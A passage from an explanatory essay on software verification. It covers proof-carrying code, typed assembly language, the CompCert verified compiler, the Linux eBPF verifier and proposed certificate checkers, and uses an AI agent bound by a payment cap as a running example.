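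The size of a proof depends heavily on the notation. A textbook chapter by Necula, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, gives the example of a proof that F implies "F and F". In the original notation, the proof contains six copies of F, and for larger formulas the repetition grows faster than the formula. A more compact notation leaves out the copies, and the checker fills them in from the formula it has already generated.

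*Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001) went further and replaced the proof with a string of bits. The host runs a simple theorem prover that often has several rules to choose from and uses the bits to decide which one to try. For Java programs, the bits were only 15% of the size of the machine code and less than a tenth of the size of the corresponding proofs. The system could handle programs of up to 100,000 lines, whereas the longest packet filter had 47 instructions.

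### Types as the proof

In the late 1990s, Greg Morrisett and colleagues developed a related approach called typed assembly language. The compiler keeps its type information all the way down to the processor's instructions. Each point that the program can jump to has a label stating what the registers must contain there, for example that register 1 holds the address of a pair of integers. The checker goes through the instructions in order. Reading from the address in register 1 gives an integer, so the checker allows the next instruction to add 5 to the result. The checker rejects the program if it uses that integer as an address or jumps to the label with something else in register 1.

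The types replace a proof, because the checker already contains the rules for reasoning about them. This makes the certificate shorter but limits the supplier to arguments that the type system can express. Necula and Lee observed that Morrisett's system still had trouble with code after a compiler had removed its bounds checks, while their own prover could handle such code.

Later versions needed fewer labels. *Inferable Object-Oriented Typed Assembly Language* presents a checker that infers many of the types in programs written in C#, a language similar to Java. It inferred all the type labels for 98% of the functions in a set of realistic programs. The type information was 17% of the size of the code and data, and the developers had to change only 2.5% of the existing compiler.

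### Why a smaller trusted base made the proofs harder

A host that used Necula's system had to trust more than the proof checker. Appel (2001) noted in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the formula generator in the Java system was a 23,000-line C program. A mistake in it could produce the wrong formula, and the host would then accept a valid proof that did not show the program was safe. The host also had to trust about 150 rules about Java's types. People had checked proofs that such rules were sound, at least for simplified versions, but no computer had checked the proofs.

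Andrew Appel's group at Princeton removed both the generator and the built-in type rules, leaving a checker for a general mathematical logic, a description of the processor and the safety policy. The processor description defines each instruction as a relation between the machine's state before it and the state after it. For example, after an instruction loads a number from memory, the chosen register must contain the number stored at the given address, and everything else must stay the same. The policy also requires the address to be readable. If an instruction would break the policy, the machine has no next state, so a program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. Appel's description of a large part of the Sparc instruction set took about 1,600 lines.

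This definition of safety is short, but the supplier now has to prove everything the earlier systems assumed. Necula took it as a rule that if x is the address of a pair of integers, the number stored at x is an integer. In Appel's system this is a theorem, and proving it requires a mathematical definition of what it means for part of a computer's memory to have a type.

The first definition treated a type as a set of values, each consisting of a memory and an address in it. It worked for data that never changes, but not for records that a program can update or for some of the self-referential types common in object-oriented programs. Appel and David McAllester solved the problem with self-referential types by defining types approximately. In their definition, a value has a type "to k steps" if no program can show otherwise in fewer than k instructions.

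Updatable records were even harder. The definition needed the memory to include a list of the type allowed at each location, but a type was a set of memories, so the collection of all types would have had to be larger than itself. This problem held up the group for more than a year, until they found a tentative solution that stored a number for each type instead of the type itself.

By 2001 the group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs. Most of this work concerned type systems, so the group did not have to repeat it for every program. Its system was also more flexible than Necula's, because a supplier could invent a new type system and send the host a proof that it was sound. The group later built a working prototype with a compiler for the core of the ML programming language. Necula accepted that his own design was less trustworthy than Appel's, but pointed out that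 it demanded less of suppliers and had already worked on very large programs.

### Untrusted agents and what the proofs covered

In 1998 Necula and Lee also proposed their scheme as a way to run untrusted mobile agents safely. Mobile agents are programs that move from one computer to another and run on each, and they don't have to involve any AI. Necula uses "agent" for the untrusted code, and the main example in the textbook chapter is a function that adds up a list of numbers. Such an agent was a finished program, so its supplier could prove it safe before sending it. When an AI agent chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, there is no finished program to prove anything about.

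Most of the proofs concerned memory and types. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a blog post by a former doctoral student of Necula's, confirms that most of the original work focused on memory safety and adds that proving what a program computes usually takes much more effort. A packet filter that rejected every packet would have satisfied Necula and Lee's safety policy. While developing Touchstone, Necula and Lee found one compiler error that their checks had missed because the faulty machine code was still type-safe. An invoice program with the same kind of proof could still send money to a fraudster.

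Necula shows how the method can also enforce other policies, such as Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file. The generator keeps a symbolic record of the calls made so far. At each call to "send", it adds to the formula the condition that the record contains no call to "read". If the supplier proves that this condition holds on every path through the program, the host needs no monitor.

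The office could treat its payment rule the same way by having the generator add the rule's conditions at every call to the payment tool. If the program reads the amount from an email, its author can prove the budget condition only if the program first checks the new total against the cap. Other policies need arguments that compilers don't already have. Necula concluded that in general a person has to help produce the proofs, and that more complex policies take more work.

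## What did certified compilers achieve?

Touchstone produced a new proof for every program it compiled. Another way to get trustworthy machine code is to prove once that the compiler is correct for every program it might compile. The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French computer science institute, began the project in 2005 and released the compiler in 2008.

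A proof about a compiler can cover more than memory and type safety. A proof that the compiler preserves program behavior would have exposed the Touchstone error that Necula and Lee's checks missed.

### One proof for every program

Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, compares several ways to trust compiled code. Write S for a source program, C for the compiled code, and S ≈ C for "C behaves as S prescribes". A certifying compiler such as Touchstone outputs C together with a proof that C meets a specification. A verified compiler outputs only C, but its developers have proved, with a computer checking every step, that

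for all S and C: Comp(S) = OK(C) ⇒ S ≈ C

Here Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepted S and produced C. The compiler may instead report an error and produce nothing. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the formula, just as an assistant that never pays anyone obeys its spending policy. So developers have to use ordinary testing to check that the compiler accepts the programs they care about.

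Translation validation leaves the compiler unverified and adds a validator, a program that compares S with C after each compilation. If someone proves that the validator accepts C only when S ≈ C, the compiler and validator together give the same guarantee as a verified compiler. The validator will sometimes reject correct code, because whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general.

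Proof-carrying code was designed for a host that receives machine code from a stranger. Such a host can't tell which compiler produced the code, so a verified compiler like CompCert helps only if the host gets the source and compiles it itself. CompCert is more useful to an organization that compiles its own software and worries about errors the compiler might introduce.

### What the theorem guarantees

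A program's observable behaviour, in Leroy's definition, includes the trace of its input and output operations. It also includes whether the program stops, runs forever or "goes wrong", which means that it performs an undefined operation such as reading outside an array. Write S ⇓ B for "S can run with behaviour B". CompCert's semantic-preservation theorem is then:

if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S cannot go wrong, then for every B: C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B

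The compiled program does only what the source program allows. Suppose someone writes the invoice program in C and makes every payment through a call to the operating system, which makes the payments part of the trace. If a proof about the source shows that the program never pays out more than 2,000 euros in a month, the compiled program never does either. The same holds for any specification of observable behaviour. Execution time and memory use do not count as observable, according to CompCert's manual, so a rule that the program must respond within a second needs separate evidence.

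The theorem doesn't require S and C to have the same behaviours, because the C standard often leaves the compiler a choice. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes f() + g(), where f prints the letter "f" and g prints "g". The standard allows either "fg" or "gf", and the code CompCert generates always prints "gf".

The condition that S cannot go wrong matters much more. In another example, a program has an array with two elements, numbered 0 and 1, and writes to element 2. The compiled code does not check array bounds. The write may land in unused memory and do no harm, or it may overwrite the address where the processor should continue when the function ends. The compiler may also delete the write because the program never uses the array again. All these outcomes are consistent with the theorem, since the C standard permits any behavior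 once a program writes outside an array's bounds. CompCert therefore doesn't make unsafe C programs safe, whereas Touchstone left a bounds check in place wherever it could not prove a read safe.

### Building the proof pass by pass

CompCert translates C into assembly language in a series of passes. Each pass either optimizes the program or rewrites it in a slightly lower-level language. The verified part currently has 15 passes and eight intermediate languages. Every language needs a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs do. If each pass preserves behaviour, the whole chain does too, so the developers could prove the passes correct one at a time.

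The proof for a pass is usually a simulation argument. The developers define a relation between states of the original program and states of the transformed one, and show that the two starting states are related. They then show that whenever the original program takes a step, the transformed program can take steps that have the same input and output and lead to a related state. The two programs therefore stay matched for the whole run.

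This argument follows the source program and shows that the compiled program has a matching run, although the theorem covers every run the compiled program might have. Leroy could work in this easier direction because the compiled code is deterministic. The run that the proof matches to the source is therefore the only one possible.

Register allocation shows why the choice of relation matters. This pass decides which of the processor's few registers will hold each variable. Take a fragment of the invoice program:

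```
1  total := spent + amount
2  left := cap − total
3  return left
```

The program never reads total after line 2, so the compiler can keep total and left in the same register. If the assistant has spent 1,600 euros and proposes to pay 350, the register contains 1,950 after line 1 and 50 after line 2. A relation that required every variable to equal the contents of its register would fail at this point, because total is still 1,950 in the original program. Leroy's relation covers only "live" variables, whose current values the program may still read:

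R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every variable r that is live at the current point

R(r) is the value of r in the original program, φ(r) is the register or memory slot the compiler assigned to r, and R′ gives the contents of that register or slot in the transformed program. With this relation, the rest of the proof is a routine check of each kind of instruction.

Finding a good assignment φ is a hard search problem, and the usual method is difficult to prove correct. CompCert runs that method as unverified code and then checks the result with a small verified checker. The checker confirms, among other things, that no two variables share a place while the program being compiled still needs both. If the check fails, compilation stops. The assignment serves as a certificate. A mistake in the search can produce slow code or no code, but the checker prevents it from producing wrong code.

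### What the proof cost, and how fast the code runs

The 2009 version of CompCert was 42,000 lines of code for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and took about three person-years. The proof made up 76% of the lines, the compilation algorithms 14% and the definitions of the languages 10%. By 2016 the total had reached 100,000 lines and six person-years. Touchstone, whose proofs covered much less, had taken three person-months.

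The developers compared the speed of the compiled programs with that of programs compiled by GCC, the GNU C compiler. GCC's optimization levels range from -O0 (none) to -O3.

| Measurement | Against -O0 | Against -O1 | Against -O2 | Against -O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leroy, PowerPC, GCC 4.0.1 | More than twice as fast | 7% slower | 12% slower | Not given |
| Leroy and colleagues, PowerPC and ARM, GCC 4 | At least twice as fast | About 10% slower | 15% slower | 20% slower |
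| CompCert's manual, 64-bit ARM, GCC 11 | About twice as fast | About 10% slower | Not given | Not given |

On 32-bit Intel processors, which have fewer registers, code compiled with the 2016 version of CompCert ran about 20% slower than code compiled with GCC at -O1. In 2009, Leroy had to assemble his own test programs because the standard collections used C features that CompCert did not support. He considered the set too small for definitive conclusions, but later measurements on other processors gave similar results.

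The gap is larger for programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic, because CompCert does not optimize loops. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) describes a research version that can move a calculation out of a loop if its result is the same in every iteration. The proof was manageable because the developers built this optimization from several simpler passes.

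### Looking for errors in a proved compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues independently tested CompCert in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's program printed a different number from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and any dependence on 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler.

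Over three years, the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert's wrong-code errors were in parts that nobody had proved correct. One program tested whether −1 is at most the value of a logical expression, which can only be 0 or 1. The comparison is true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. This error and five like it came from the unverified code that prepares a C program for the verified passes. In response, the developers extended the proof to cover more of that code.

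Another problem was in the specification. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a 16-bit limit on a number in its instructions, so CompCert generated instructions with numbers that were too large. The assembler, which turns assembly language into machine code, rejected them, so the mistake did not produce a faulty program.

Csmith had found errors in the middle part of every other compiler it tested, where the optimizations take place. It found none in that part of CompCert, even after about six years of processor time. Csmith was designed mainly to test this part of a compiler, so the result is strong evidence that the proof worked. But the programs it generated did not use floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, so the experiment provides no evidence about those features.

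Leroy had already listed what a user of CompCert must trust, including the formal definitions of C and assembly language, the unverified parts of the compiler, the software that turns the Coq code into a running program, and Coq itself. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined these parts in detail in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. They cite an estimate that developers find one critical bug in Coq per year, but think it very unlikely that such a bug would accidentally let a wrong optimization through. The errors they describe in CompCert were mostly at the boundary with the processor. For example, a mistake in the unverified code for copying blocks of memory affected four processor families and made CompCert produce incorrect programs without warning.

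Some of the specification errors were more subtle. CompCert's assembly language includes shorthand instructions, which unverified code expands into several real ones. The expansion may overwrite registers, and the specification has to list which ones. For several processors, the lists were incomplete. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert never kept lasting data in the omitted registers. But a developer could have added an optimization that did and proved it correct under the incomplete specification, and the compiler could still have generated wrong code.

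Definitions can also differ between projects. seL4 is an operating system kernel with its own machine-checked proof. Its lead designer, Gernot Heiser, argued against compiling it with CompCert because he could not be certain that CompCert's definition of C matched the one in seL4's proofs. He preferred to compile with GCC and validate the output.

CompCert's theorem covers compilation only as far as a data structure that represents assembly code, which outside tools then convert to machine code. CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the ML programming language, generates machine code directly, and its proof covers that step. Its users don't have to trust a separate assembler, but they still rely on a description of the processor. CakeML later had a problem with oversized numbers in instructions for MIPS-64 processors, similar to the one in CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé are not convinced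 that generating code directly from a proof assistant is safer than using an ordinary compiler for the last stage, because everyday use tests ordinary compilers much more thoroughly.

### Flight control and nuclear power

Airbus was interested in CompCert because of how its engineers verified flight control software. Aviation rules require a manufacturer to show that the machine code of such software corresponds to its source. Airbus generated most of the source from a library of standard symbols and turned off all compiler optimization, so each symbol always produced the same few patterns of machine code. Engineers could verify those patterns once instead of after every compilation.

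A proof of semantic preservation offered a way to turn optimization back on. In *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues (2012) used CompCert to compile about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight control program. Compared with Airbus's existing compiler, CompCert reduced a task's worst-case execution time by 10.6% on average and code size by 13.8%. Most of the speedup came from keeping values in registers instead of repeatedly writing them to memory. The group was still working out how to satisfy the certification rules.

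MTU, a German engine manufacturer, adopted CompCert for the control units of diesel engines that drive emergency generators in nuclear power plants. New bugs kept turning up in its previous compiler, and MTU had to assess each one and sometimes change its own code. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that the switch lowered worst-case processor load by about 28% and stack memory use by about 40% compared with the old compiler, which MTU had run with optimization off.

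The switch required only one change to the C source, but MTU's engineers had to write the code that responds to hardware interrupts by hand in assembly. They also needed evidence for everything CompCert's theorem didn't cover. They used Astrée, an analysis tool, to prove that the source had no undefined behaviour. Another tool, Valex, compared the final machine code with CompCert's assembly code, and a set of tests covered the preprocessor, which prepares the source files for compilation.

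AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, announced in *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) that the compiler had qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional aircraft. For the first time, a manufacturer could claim certification credit under the aviation software standard DO-178C for using a particular compiler. Formal verification of the source code can now replace some of the tests on the machine code. AbsInt carried out the qualification, which CompCert's website describes as "a huge effort", with guidance from Airbus.

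According to AbsInt's *Factsheet CompCert C Compiler*, anyone can download the source code and proofs, and researchers can use the compiler for free. Commercial users buy licences from AbsInt, which has sold CompCert since 2015. Development continues, with version 3.18 released in August 2026.

### What users gave up

CompCert's users had to wait for parts of C that other compilers already handled. CompCert gained full support for goto, which jumps to another point in a function, in 2009, support for 64-bit integers in 2013, and support for an unusual form of the switch statement in 2022. Bit fields, which pack several small values into one machine word, worked for years only through an unverified translation and became part of the proof in 2021. These delays had little effect on MTU, because its own safety rules already excluded bit fields and several other features.

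Each addition to the verified part needs a proof as well as code. In 2009, specifying and proving a single pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines. Leroy and colleagues also avoided static single assignment, a standard way of representing programs inside a compiler, because researchers did not understand its theory well enough when the project began. Without it, some analyses were slower and some optimizations weaker. The compiler supports the main desktop and embedded processor families, but each one needs its own formal description. On Windows, the public version requires Cygwin, a package that imitates a Unix system.

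CompCert's effect on the speed of compiled code depends on what a developer would otherwise use. A developer who normally used GCC at -O3 would have lost about 20% on the 2016 benchmarks. Airbus and MTU measured gains because they had already turned optimization off to make their machine code easier to verify, and CompCert's proof justified turning some of it back on.

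## Why did simpler checkers spread while proofs stayed rare?

CompCert has users in aviation, nuclear power and a few other fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Much simpler checkers run almost everywhere. Web browsers check WebAssembly programs before running them, and the Linux kernel checks eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load to extend it. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues write in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) that the Linux checker runs on billions of devices. That checker mainly makes sure that a program stays within its memory and eventually stops. Necula and Lee's packet filters came with proofs of much the same properties in 1996, so stronger guarantees don't explain why the simpler checkers spread.

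### The usual explanations

The labour of proof is a common explanation. It explains why few organizations prove their software fully correct, but not why so few adopted automatic proofs of memory safety. The seL4 project spent about 20 person-years on a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C, and CompCert also took years of work, but those proofs cover far more than memory safety. Touchstone, which generated its proofs automatically, took only a few months' work.

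Compatibility with existing software was a bigger obstacle for the automatic proofs. *Open Problems With Certifying Compilation*, a 2005 talk at the USENIX Security Symposium, pointed out that a compiler can produce such proofs if the source language is type-safe, but most of the code that needed to be trustworthy was in C or C++. A plausible inference is that this put companies off, since they would have had to rewrite their programs or prove them safe by hand.

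The same talk listed policies beyond type safety as an open problem, and they are still hard to define. According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a central design problem is defining a safety policy that the proof generator and the kernel's checker can share. The policy has to cover every kernel function that a program may call and change when those functions change. But this difficulty alone cannot explain the gap in adoption, because the checkers that spread also enforce only simple policies.

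There is good evidence that proofs are hard to maintain when code changes. Shachnai and colleagues work on Agni, which translates part of the Linux checker's C code into logical formulas and uses an SMT solver to prove that part sound. The proof took a few hours for older kernels. After the kernel's developers made a shared routine more complicated, the solver ran for weeks without finishing. The group got the proof to finish again by splitting it into smaller parts, but first had to change some of the kernel's code. Maintenance matters less for a certifying compiler, which generates a new proof whenever the program changes.

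The last explanation is that easier substitutes were good enough. A signature shows who supplied a program, a sandbox confines it while it runs, and a safe language prevents most memory errors without extra effort from the programmer. Necula and Lee's filters were somewhat faster than filters with inserted checks, but few customers would set up a proof system for that gain. This is probably the best explanation for why proofs of memory safety stayed rare, although the evidence is circumstantial. Signatures do not always replace checks. Alden (2025) reported for LWN, a Linux news site, that the kernel's developers had accepted a way to sign eBPF programs, for users who wanted to load only approved programs, but the kernel still checks the signed programs.

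### Java and WebAssembly

Java appeared in 1995 and let web browsers run programs from websites that the user had no reason to trust. Before such a program runs, Java's verifier confirms, for example, that no instruction uses a number as a memory address. The original verifier had to work out the type of every value, going over loops repeatedly until nothing changed. In the late 1990s Eva Rose adapted the idea of proof-carrying code to reduce this work for small devices. In her method, the compiler records the types at each point where paths through the program meet, and the verifier confirms them in a single pass. Java 6 introduced such a record, the StackMapTable, in 2006, and Java 7 made it compulsory for newly compiled programs. The table is a light form of certificate, and a false one cannot make the verifier accept a bad program, though it can make it reject a good one. The compiler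 writes the table automatically, so most Java programmers have never heard of it.

WebAssembly, which the major browsers adopted in 2017, is a low-level language that compilers can produce from C, C++, Rust and other languages. Its designers left out arbitrary jumps. A program consists of nested blocks, and each block declares the types of the values it takes and returns, so a browser can check the whole program in one pass. This validation guarantees that every instruction receives values of the right type and that the program calls only its own functions and those the browser has given it. As the program runs, the browser confines it to its own area of memory, so a faulty C program can still corrupt its own data but not the browser's. WebAssembly therefore avoided the compatibility problem, because developers could safely run their existing C code in the browser even if it contained such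 faults.

### What the Linux verifier checks

eBPF grew out of the Berkeley Packet Filter, the interpreter that Necula and Lee compared with their own filters. Engineers now use it for networking, security, monitoring and scheduling. Without it, they would have to write a kernel module, which can crash the machine, or persuade the kernel's developers to add the feature.

The kernel's verifier checks each program when a user loads it. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rex*, list what it looks for:

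- The program accesses only memory it may use, and uses the right type of data there.
- It releases every lock and other kernel resource that it acquires, and holds only one lock at a time.
- It terminates.
- It does not overflow the stack, the small area of memory for its function calls.

An eBPF program can interact with the rest of the kernel only through about 200 helper functions. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza, Zavalía and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a program cannot allocate memory as it runs, has a single thread, and gets 512 bytes of stack.

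The verifier goes through the program path by path. For every register, it keeps a range of possible values and a record of which bits have known values. If a register holds a value between 5 and 15 and the program tests whether it is greater than 10, the verifier narrows the range to 11–15 on one path and 5–10 on the other. Before each memory access, it compares the range with the size of the memory. It rejects the program if any value in the range could break a rule.

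LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* (2026) explains that the verifier checks a simple loop one iteration at a time until the loop ends. The verifier stops after processing a million instructions, so a loop of ten instructions that repeats 200,000 times could fail the check even though it obviously ends. The verifier is a practical version of the checker that accepts only programs that stop within 100 steps.

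### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that fails verification. The program writes n bytes to an 800-byte buffer, where n is between 0 and 800, then writes at most 800 − n more bytes starting at position n. The second write can never go past byte 800, because n + (800 − n) = 800. But the verifier tracks the ranges of the starting position and the length separately. Each can be as high as 800, so the verifier calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600.

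Jia and colleagues looked for such cases in the histories of popular eBPF projects. They found 72 changes that developers had made only so that the verifier would accept a safe program, and added two cases from research projects. In 27 of the 74 cases, developers split a program into smaller ones or simplified it to stay within the verifier's limits. In 22 they made the compiler produce different instructions, and in 15 they rearranged code so that the verifier could analyze it. Nine cases involved bugs in the verifier, and in the remaining case developers had to rewrite standard library functions.

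One of the research projects, a cache that speeds up web services, should have needed two eBPF programs, but its developers had to write seven. In Cilium, which manages network connections between applications in data centres, the compiler copied a memory address with a 32-bit instruction, so the verifier treated the address as an ordinary number and blocked the program from using it. Cilium's developers got around this by writing that step in assembly language. According to the kernel's own documentation, cited in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025), developers can find out whether a program will pass only by trying to load it.

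Dwivedi (2026) writes in *Redesign Verification Errors* that the BPF verifier's error messages were so unclear that even experts sometimes had to read its source code to understand a rejection, and calls the problem "a drag on wider BPF adoption". Linux 7.3 therefore has new error messages that point to the relevant line of the program and show which earlier steps led to the failure.

A false rejection can also do damage. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes an error that affected the kernel for more than three years. Suppose the verifier's information about a register's bits implies that it holds exactly 15, but its recorded range is 0–15. If the program tests whether the register is at most 10, the test must fail, but an older version of the verifier checked only the range and followed the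 path where the test succeeds. It eventually computed a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10, which meant that the path could never run. The verifier then reset the range to "any value" and continued, which could make harmless code look unsafe. In one incident, it rejected Cilium's valid programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of machines lost its network connections.

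### Errors in the verifier itself

The verifier has also been unsound. Shachnai and colleagues used Agni on 16 kernel versions and found 27 previously unknown bugs in the code that tracks register values. Kernel developers had since fixed all of them by accident while making unrelated changes. Six operations were still unsound when the group examined them in isolation. No program could exploit this, because a later step corrected the results, but a change to that step could have exposed the errors. Kernel developers accepted fixes for all six.

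Vishwanathan and colleagues report that Agni has since proved the verifier's arithmetic and branching operations sound for kernels up to a test version of Linux 7.1. Cai and colleagues report that the kernel's automatic tests now include Agni. Academics did most of this work, but the kernel's developers were evidently willing to use proofs that other people had written. They accepted a new multiplication routine from the group and were more interested in its proof of correctness than in its speed.

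eBPF spread long before anyone had proved these operations sound. One reason may be that most systems no longer let ordinary users load eBPF programs. Jia and colleagues say that the verifier mainly protects the kernel from mistakes by administrators who already have full control of the machine, because stopping malicious programs turned out to be too difficult. A checker that catches nearly all mistakes is useful for that purpose even if an attacker could find a way around it.

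### Certificates return to the kernel

Nelson, Wang and Torlak proposed bringing proof-carrying code back to the kernel in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (2021), because they were worried about bugs that let malicious programs through. Cai and colleagues report that the proofs were very large and the project was disbanded. It is one of the few proof projects whose failure has a recorded cause.

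Hao Sun and Zhendong Su tried a more limited approach with the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which they presented at SOSP, a conference on operating systems, in 2025. BCF keeps the existing verifier and asks for a proof only when the verifier is about to reject a program. For the 800-byte buffer, it works as follows:

1. The verifier goes back over the instructions that led to the problem and records the exact calculation, not just the ranges.
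2. It builds a formula that says the second write goes too far: 0 ≤ n ≤ 800 and n + (800 − n) > 800.
3. An SMT solver outside the kernel shows that the formula has no solution and returns a proof.
4. The kernel checks the proof and continues with the rest of the program.

The proof in this example is 33 steps long and 852 bytes in size. *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) reports proofs ranging from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, with the largest taking just under three seconds to check. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only a checker of about 5,000. With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected, and the programmers did not have to write any proofs.

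Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF in the kernel, replied that his message was "not a review yet" and that many of the failures looked similar (Starovoitov, 2025). He asked which weaknesses of the verifier BCF addressed beyond the three examples in the paper. If there were only a few, the developers could perhaps fix them directly, though he did not say so. Sun (2025) replied that the collection contained 1,588 files, many of them compiled from the same source with different settings. The 512 were those that made the verifier go through a different analysis. Sun could offer only a rough list of error messages, not a full classification. So the figure of 403 shows that BCF works on many programs, but not how many different problems it solves.

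BCF's checker had serious errors of its own. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while trying to describe the checker formally. One rule simplified the comparison y × a < x × a without multiplying, assuming that multiplying by a positive a preserves the order of y and x. This is true of ordinary integers but not of machine arithmetic. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 overflows to −128, so with y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2 the comparison is true even though 64 is greater than 0. Cai and colleagues used this error to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as a proof of any claim. The checker also failed to check some other steps at all, and an attacker could have used them to load an unsafe program.

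Cai and colleagues then built a replacement, Keel, and proved it correct in the proof assistant Lean. Keel rejects the forged certificates and checks genuine ones 1.3 times as fast overall. The two proofs that connect its C code to the Lean version are about 65,000 lines long and were written with help from AI tools. The kernel accepted the same 1,226 of the 1,588 files with either checker. The bugs therefore made little difference to honest users, but they show that even a small checker can be wrong.

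Other proposals would replace more of the existing verifier. In *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), programmers annotate their C code to explain why it is safe. A compiler translates the annotations along with the program, and a small checker examines the result. This allows more kinds of programs but requires someone to write the annotations. Hamza and colleagues instead infer types automatically outside the kernel and send them with the program, much as Java's compiler does. Fink's prototype sends loop invariants, so the kernel need not check a loop one iteration at a time. The prototype covers only some eBPF programs so far.

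None of these systems appears to have become part of the standard kernel by late 2026. Sun had submitted BCF as a request for comments, and a year later Cai and colleagues still tested Keel on a kernel they had patched with BCF. Borkmann's August 2026 summary of the eBPF changes in Linux 7.3 includes the new error messages and further work on signatures, but no certificate checker. In a proposal for an October conference talk, Fink was still asking kernel developers whether the approach was useful and whether anyone could maintain a shared policy.

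### Replacing the verifier with a safe language

Jia and colleagues argue that a better verifier would not solve the problem. Programmers write in a high-level language and follow its rules, but the verifier checks the compiled instructions against different rules. As long as compilers and the verifier are developed separately, the verifier will reject some correct programs for reasons that don't appear in the source code.

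Their system, Rex, therefore removes the verifier. Programmers write extensions in a safe subset of the language Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory and type errors. Rex deals with the rest while the extension runs, by checking array bounds and, where necessary, stack use, and by using a timer to stop any extension that runs too long. It records the locks and other resources each extension acquires, so it can release them if it has to stop the extension. A long loop is no longer a reason to reject an extension in advance. In Jia and colleagues' tests, Rex extensions were about as fast as eBPF ones.

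But the kernel's safety then depends on the Rust compiler, which is larger than the verifier, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Developers have to write their extensions in Rust, and a program that would have failed the verifier's check may now fail while running. Rex then removes that program and any other extensions that share data with it. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a large extension from a trusted administrator, which is Rex's intended use. Jia and colleagues expect small programs such as packet filters to stay with eBPF. Like CompCert, Rex would not help a host that receives compiled code from a stranger.

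### Bitcoin and Ethereum

Cryptocurrencies offer a rough market test of restricted languages. A Bitcoin payment can include conditions written in a language called Script, for example that two of three people must sign. Script has no loops, so the length of a script limits how long it can run, which matters because thousands of computers have to run it. Ethereum, which started in 2015, has a general-purpose language with loops. It charges a fee for every step instead of restricting the language. If the sender's payment runs out, Ethereum stops the program and cancels its effects, so every program eventually stops, as it would with any step limit.

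Developers of lending services, exchanges and other complex applications mostly chose Ethereum and similar systems. They did so even after an attacker exploited a mistake in an Ethereum program called The DAO in 2016 and took currency worth more than 50 million dollars. The fee limit did not prevent the attack, because the program terminated.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loops. Ethereum's white paper also criticized Script because its programs could not store information between transactions, control exactly how much someone withdrew, or read other data from the blockchain. Bitcoin long remained the more valuable currency, so its restricted language did not stop people from using it for payments. The restriction seems to have been acceptable for a simple task but a serious drawback for developers who wanted to build something else.

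### Who paid and who gained

The cases differ in who did the extra work and in what the check made possible.

| Case | Who did most of the extra work | What the check made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Java's verifier | Developers of compilers and of Java itself | Running programs from unknown websites |
| WebAssembly | Developers of compilers and browsers | Running fast, low-level code from unknown websites |
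| eBPF | Programmers who write extensions | Extending a running kernel with less risk of crashing it |
| CompCert | Its developers, and the engineers who certify products | Using compiler optimization where certification had discouraged it |
| Proof-carrying packet filters | Suppliers of the filters | Faster filters, which the kernel could already run more slowly |

Java and WebAssembly put almost none of the burden on ordinary programmers, which may be enough to explain their success. eBPF is more informative because its programmers do carry a burden. They accept it because they can extend the kernel in ways that would otherwise require risking a crash or waiting for a new kernel. CompCert's industrial users also gained something that their certification rules had made hard to get, whereas the packet filters offered only more speed.

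This pattern comes from a few cases whose outcomes were already known, so it is an untested hypothesis. Ethereum also shows that people will accept an unrestricted language, and large losses, if nobody stops them. If the pattern holds for AI agents, an office has good reason to accept a restricted agent if it would not otherwise let one access its bank account, and much less reason if an unrestricted agent already pays its invoices.

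## Has AI made proofs cheap?

People spent years writing the proofs for CompCert and seL4. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 200,000 lines of proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. In 2026, AI agents began to write proofs of this size and larger.

### Why nobody has to trust the writer

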